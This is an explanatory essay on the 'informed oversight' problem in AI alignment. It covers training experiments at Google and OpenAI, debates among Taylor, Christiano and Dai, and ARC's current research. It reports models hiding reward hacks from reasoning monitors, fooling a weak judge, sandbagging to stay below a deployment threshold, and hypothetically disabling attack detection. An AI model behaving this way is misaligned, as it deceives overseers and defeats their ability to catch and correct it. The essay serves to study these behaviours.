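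*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives detailed figures. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

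In a comparable run without the reasoning visible, mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the mentions to stop.

The result matches the low-λ case in the table. Admitting to a shortcut lowered the model's reward, nothing rewarded it for being informative, and it learned to admit less while continuing to take shortcuts. This is fairly good evidence that the incentive to withhold information, which Christiano worried about in 2016, affects real training. But it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. The run also had no reward for informative reports, so it can't show how a model would behave with one.

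### Confessions with a separate reward

OpenAI tested something much closer to Christiano's separate objectives in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). A model answers a request as usual and is then told to write a "confession". The confession lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

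A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model can admit to cheating and keep the reward it gained. The flaw in rewarding Info was that it gave the agent an incentive to misbehave in order to have something to report. That incentive is weaker here because an accurate statement that the answer followed the rules can also earn a high score.

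OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's definition suggests that this is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half the cases, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its violations. OpenAI found that most of the failures to confess came from confusion, such as not noticing a mistake, rather than an attempt to mislead.

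Another experiment used a weak judge that the model could fool. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting bad answers as training went on. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly all of its violations.

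In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. A model with a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader will learn to cheat. Even if lying in the confession would also succeed 50% of the time, the model can usually show exactly how it cheated, and the judge can check this with a much higher success rate, so honesty earns more reward than lying.

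This argument is weaker when lies are hard to catch. If the judge would accept a false denial 99% of the time but understand a true account of subtle sabotage only 90% of the time, training favours the denial. In the cat picture example, B can verify a confession but cannot disprove a denial, so both could earn full reward. Taylor and colleagues considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system failing to think of a particular strategy. Confession training may depend on this, at least for a model that can predict which lies its judge will believe.

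Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training the model with a somewhat improved method. When the model had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to name the instruction it had broken. But training appeared to make confessions worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), in which the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures on this test, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay below the threshold, so an overseer would not learn its motive.

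The agenda's question about unforeseen offences is also still open. A confession in ordinary language improves on a list of books because it can describe any offence. But Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer honestly about what people ask and leave out what they didn't know to ask about. They expect written reasoning to reveal these omissions better, since it doesn't follow a fixed structure.

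The larger difference between confessions and the 2016 proposal is how the answer is rewarded. Christiano and Taylor wanted the report to help B score the action correctly, so that A would learn to do better work. OpenAI's method gets honest reports by not letting them affect that score. Under this method, A in the plagiarism example would earn 0.9 for copying the book and a further reward for naming the book. OpenAI therefore describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it. Developers can use confessions to find and repair a faulty grader, but if they deducted reward from every answer whose confession admitted a violation, the model would again have a reason to hide violations.

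## Why Taylor stopped in 2017, and Christiano's reply

Taylor, the agenda's lead author, stopped working on it within a year of its release. Taylor explained why in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, a statement of personal views, not MIRI's. It came out in June 2017 or shortly before. Bensinger (2017) listed it among the new forum posts in *June 2017 Newsletter* on 16 June.

The only concrete work Taylor lists since the paper was on inductive ambiguity identification, the agenda's name for noticing when training data leaves a case ambiguous. Taylor had posted some ideas about it but now thought they were probably a dead end. Researchers understood the other problems slightly better, but still too vaguely to lead to solutions. Taylor doesn't mention informed oversight, and the entropy proposal came out before the paper.

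Taylor was officially in charge of the agenda but spent most of the time on other projects. Taylor worked on logical induction around September 2016, then on why Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed, and then on a separate problem about induction and on strategy questions until April 2017. (The post dates the last two to 2016, apparently by mistake.) Taylor thought this was mostly the right choice, though it had made the official story somewhat misleading.

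Few people spent much time on these problems, so the lack of results is weak evidence that the problems can't be solved. But Taylor suspected that other work kept seeming more attractive because these problems were so hard.

### Important problems without a clear way in

Taylor's main explanation is that the problems were chosen because they seemed important and "plausibly solveable", even though nobody had a strong intuition about how to solve them. Typically, the case for a problem was that an existing approach had known flaws and there was a vague reason to think something better was possible, such as that humans seem to manage it.

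Taylor contrasts this with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Before anyone found the method, researchers could already strongly believe that some procedure would solve many of these problems in the limit, as computing time grows. Such an intuition can be wrong, but it is based on a definite model that researchers can learn from by testing.

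The AAMLS problems also had no clear mathematical test for a solution. Taylor preferred theory to experiments, and theory made little progress when it wasn't clear how to state a problem mathematically. Taylor doubted that there was a recognisable mathematical statement of the problem of giving a system goals about the world instead of about its sensor readings.

Taylor had also come to think that some central problems were philosophically hard. If the current way of thinking about a problem is confused, stating it formally preserves the confusion. Taylor found it hard to imagine what the premises or conclusion of a reassuring proof would be.

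These criticisms are about the agenda as a whole and apply only partly to informed oversight, which did have a mathematical test, at least in simple cases. The Arbital article states exactly what B's scores must satisfy, and in the oracle model one can count the queries B needs. The test is harder to apply when the overseer is a person and the output is an essay, because nobody has a formula for U or for what a person will conclude from a report.

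The criticism of plausibility arguments fits much better. The argument for having A write a report was that scoring the output alone fails and more information should help, but there was no strong model of why A would report honestly.

MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) lists the departures of Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author of the agenda. In *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI still called the AAMLS problems highly important but said it had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The researchers who had worked on them had moved on to other projects on good terms.

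Taylor still recommended the paper, especially to people who hadn't thought much about AI safety, as a list of problems to puzzle over and an example of a useful way of thinking. But Taylor no longer wanted to follow any fixed agenda, because every agenda, including Christiano's, seemed to Taylor either to contain "impossible" problems or to ignore large parts of alignment. Taylor advised newcomers to form their own view of how to solve the whole problem.

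### The overseer as a limited reasoner

Taylor discussed informed oversight by name again in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, which Taylor wrote after leaving MIRI and published no later than 20 August 2017. Taylor argues there that a formal analysis of informed oversight has to model humans as computationally bounded, meaning that they can't work out everything that follows from what they know.

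Taylor explains the difficulty mainly through ALBA's amplification step. No existing model of an agent would make the scheme work, and even with a suitable model, showing that humans fit it would be hard. Informed oversight has a similar requirement.

The cat pictures show why the limits on B's reasoning matter. Standard probability theory describes an ideal reasoner that knows every mathematical consequence of what it knows. An ideal overseer could calculate C's private key from the public key and read any hidden message. A real overseer can't, so proving that its scores are reliable requires specifying what it will believe about calculations it has no time to do. Logical induction helps only partly, because its guarantees hold in the limit but B has to score each picture in a limited time.

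Taylor traced much of the trouble to a mismatch between humans and the systems ALBA aligns. Those systems learn from feedback, but feedback doesn't fully explain how humans reason. For example, a philosopher can't check whether an argument was right in the way a person can repeatedly check whether an object is a cat.

Taylor also generalised the complaint about plausibility arguments. ALBA depends on amplification, informed oversight and red teams each being workable, and people who believe something is plausible don't usually have a strong enough model to prove it. Taylor made an exception for fields like mathematics and puzzle games, where people can search systematically for a proof or disproof. Taylor understood alignment much better because of ALBA, but didn't know how to take the theory much further.

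Christiano replied that theory could handle all three parts with a realistic amount of philosophical progress. He thought the analysis could use concepts such as optimisation power (roughly, how strongly a process pushes towards a particular result) without a model of bounded reasoning. He wanted an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, with very good evidence for them, and did not expect a formal proof.

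Christiano also had strong intuitions that the approach would work, and expected to learn something substantial if it failed. By Taylor's standard, that was a good reason for Christiano to continue, even if it wasn't one for Taylor.

The oracle model partly supports both Taylor and Christiano. It measures effort in queries and needs no theory of the human mind, so Taylor's requirement is too strong if it covers every useful analysis. But B misses the cheat despite making far more queries than A, so comparing their total optimisation power can't settle whether oversight works. A guarantee that it works also has to include an account of what B knows, which is closer to what Taylor was asking for.

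### What would justify trusting the overseer

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, pressed Christiano on what kind of evidence could be good enough. Dai thought researchers could either work out formally what good reasoning is or show that an AI's reasoning leads to roughly the outcomes a group of humans would reach under ideal conditions. Dai thought the second would be very hard to show for any specific design.

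Christiano wanted to show the weaker claim that the AI is competent and its reasoning doesn't introduce optimisation for anything bad. He compared this to using a toaster. Suppose an engineer less capable than the user in every respect builds the toaster while the user watches for tricks, and it then makes toast. The user can reasonably trust it without a philosophical theory of how engineers design toasters.

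Dai answered that people trust toasters because they have a lot of experience with things other humans have made. An AI may also face other very capable AIs that look for its mistakes, so a rare error that would be harmless in a textbook could be dangerous.

The toaster example resembles the 2016 version of informed oversight, in which the overseer is more capable than the agent, except that the user has also watched and understood the work.

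### Knowing what the agent knows

Christiano noted that by the end of 2016 informed oversight no longer seemed the most serious problem. By 2019 he had restated the problem more broadly, saying that the overseer has to know everything the agent knows about how good an action is. Seeing everything the agent sees isn't enough, because the agent may understand more of it.

In Christiano's new example, an agent protects a computer network and gets a high reward when its user concludes that nobody attacked. The agent could earn the same reward by disabling whatever would have revealed an attack. B might see every bit that crosses the network and still not notice, because a harmless-looking sequence can do a lot of damage.

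Dai asked why B couldn't give a low score to any action it doesn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. An agent that had to avoid them would be less useful than a competing system trained without this restriction. Making the overseer more capable later might not help, because by then there would be more sophisticated actions with the same problem.

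Dai then suggested that B could approve an action because similar ones had worked before. But B would be relying on results that merely looked good, and A might know why they weren't good. Asking A for an explanation wouldn't be enough either. B sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, and A may have learned complicated patterns from its training data that a short explanation can't convey.

Dai proposed that B might examine the training data too. Christiano thought this was a reason the problem might be solvable, but there was no guarantee that B would learn as much from the data as A had. Training repeatedly adjusts A's parameters until they produce successful actions, whereas B would have to extract the same knowledge by some explicit procedure.

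Dai was also puzzled that the agent now seemed more capable than its overseer, since ALBA was based on the opposite assumption. Christiano answered that informed oversight is the step meant to make the overseer more capable in a stronger sense, by ensuring that it knows "every particular thing the agent knows". This largely removes the difference between the versions of the problem with stronger and weaker overseers, since both overseers need the agent's knowledge.

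Christiano tried to make this precise in *Towards formalizing universality*, which introduces "ascription universality". A question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. If B were better informed than A, A could not predict an error in B's scores, because B would already have any information A could use to predict it. This would give a reason for the efficiency condition from the Arbital article to hold. It was an open question whether large teams of people can reach this standard, or whether some useful reasoning is beyond human understanding.

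Dai asked whether the overseer would have to understand everything a model does. Christiano said the overseer only has to understand what facts the model knows. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably doesn't know anything its user doesn't, although running it is much easier than designing the same line by hand.

Dai still worried that B might be unable to rule out a program that tells the truth only when B can check. Christiano thought such a program would probably not be catastrophic unless it was also trying to push the system off course.

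### The theory at the Alignment Research Center

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that still works on the theory. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is an ARC researcher's personal account of the current plan. ARC wants to watch a neural network as it trains and pass each new fact the network learns to a separate estimator. The estimator would calculate how likely the network is to do something catastrophic, and further training would reduce that probability.

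Suppose the network learns that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. The estimator would learn this too, so it would assign a higher risk to a plan that relied on nobody else knowing. The researcher calls such an overseer "epistemically competitive".

Results in cryptography suggest that nobody could feasibly extract all these facts from a finished network. Similarly, B could not feasibly extract z in the oracle model without a log of A's queries. ARC wants a log that covers the agent's whole training instead of a single piece of work.

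The estimator must also never extrapolate from behaviour it has checked to behaviour it hasn't. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of the numbers below 2^30 and finds that 530 have an even number of prime factors. Ordinary sampling would estimate that 53% of all the numbers below 2^30 do. ARC's kind of estimator starts from 50% and adjusts only for the numbers it has checked, so it ends at about 50.000003%. It would move further only if someone supplied a reason to expect an even number of prime factors more often. This property is useful against a network that behaves well whenever anyone tests it.

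ARC has an estimator of this kind for a simple type of neural network. When the network's parameters are chosen at random, it predicts the network's average output more efficiently, on average, than sampling does. For trained networks, which are far from random, the estimator also needs a description of the structure that training added. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this step.

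The plan avoids Taylor's objection about modelling humans. The overseer is now an algorithm that researchers can design, so they can analyse it without proving how people reason. They still need a theory of bounded reasoning, because the estimator has to make good guesses with limited computing time. They also still need human judgement to define what counts as a good outcome. ARC's plan requires a mathematical function for this, playing the role of U, and the researcher considers it the most neglected part of the work.

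ARC has partly answered the objection about plausibility arguments. Its "Matching Sampling Principle" holds that every type of network has an estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random settings. Researchers can test this on one type of network at a time and easily recognise success, which Taylor found lacking in the AAMLS problems. But informed oversight also depends on an estimator being able to pick up every fact a network learns during training, and the researcher says only that this "seems likely". ARC also hopes to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has yet turned this into a well-defined conjecture.
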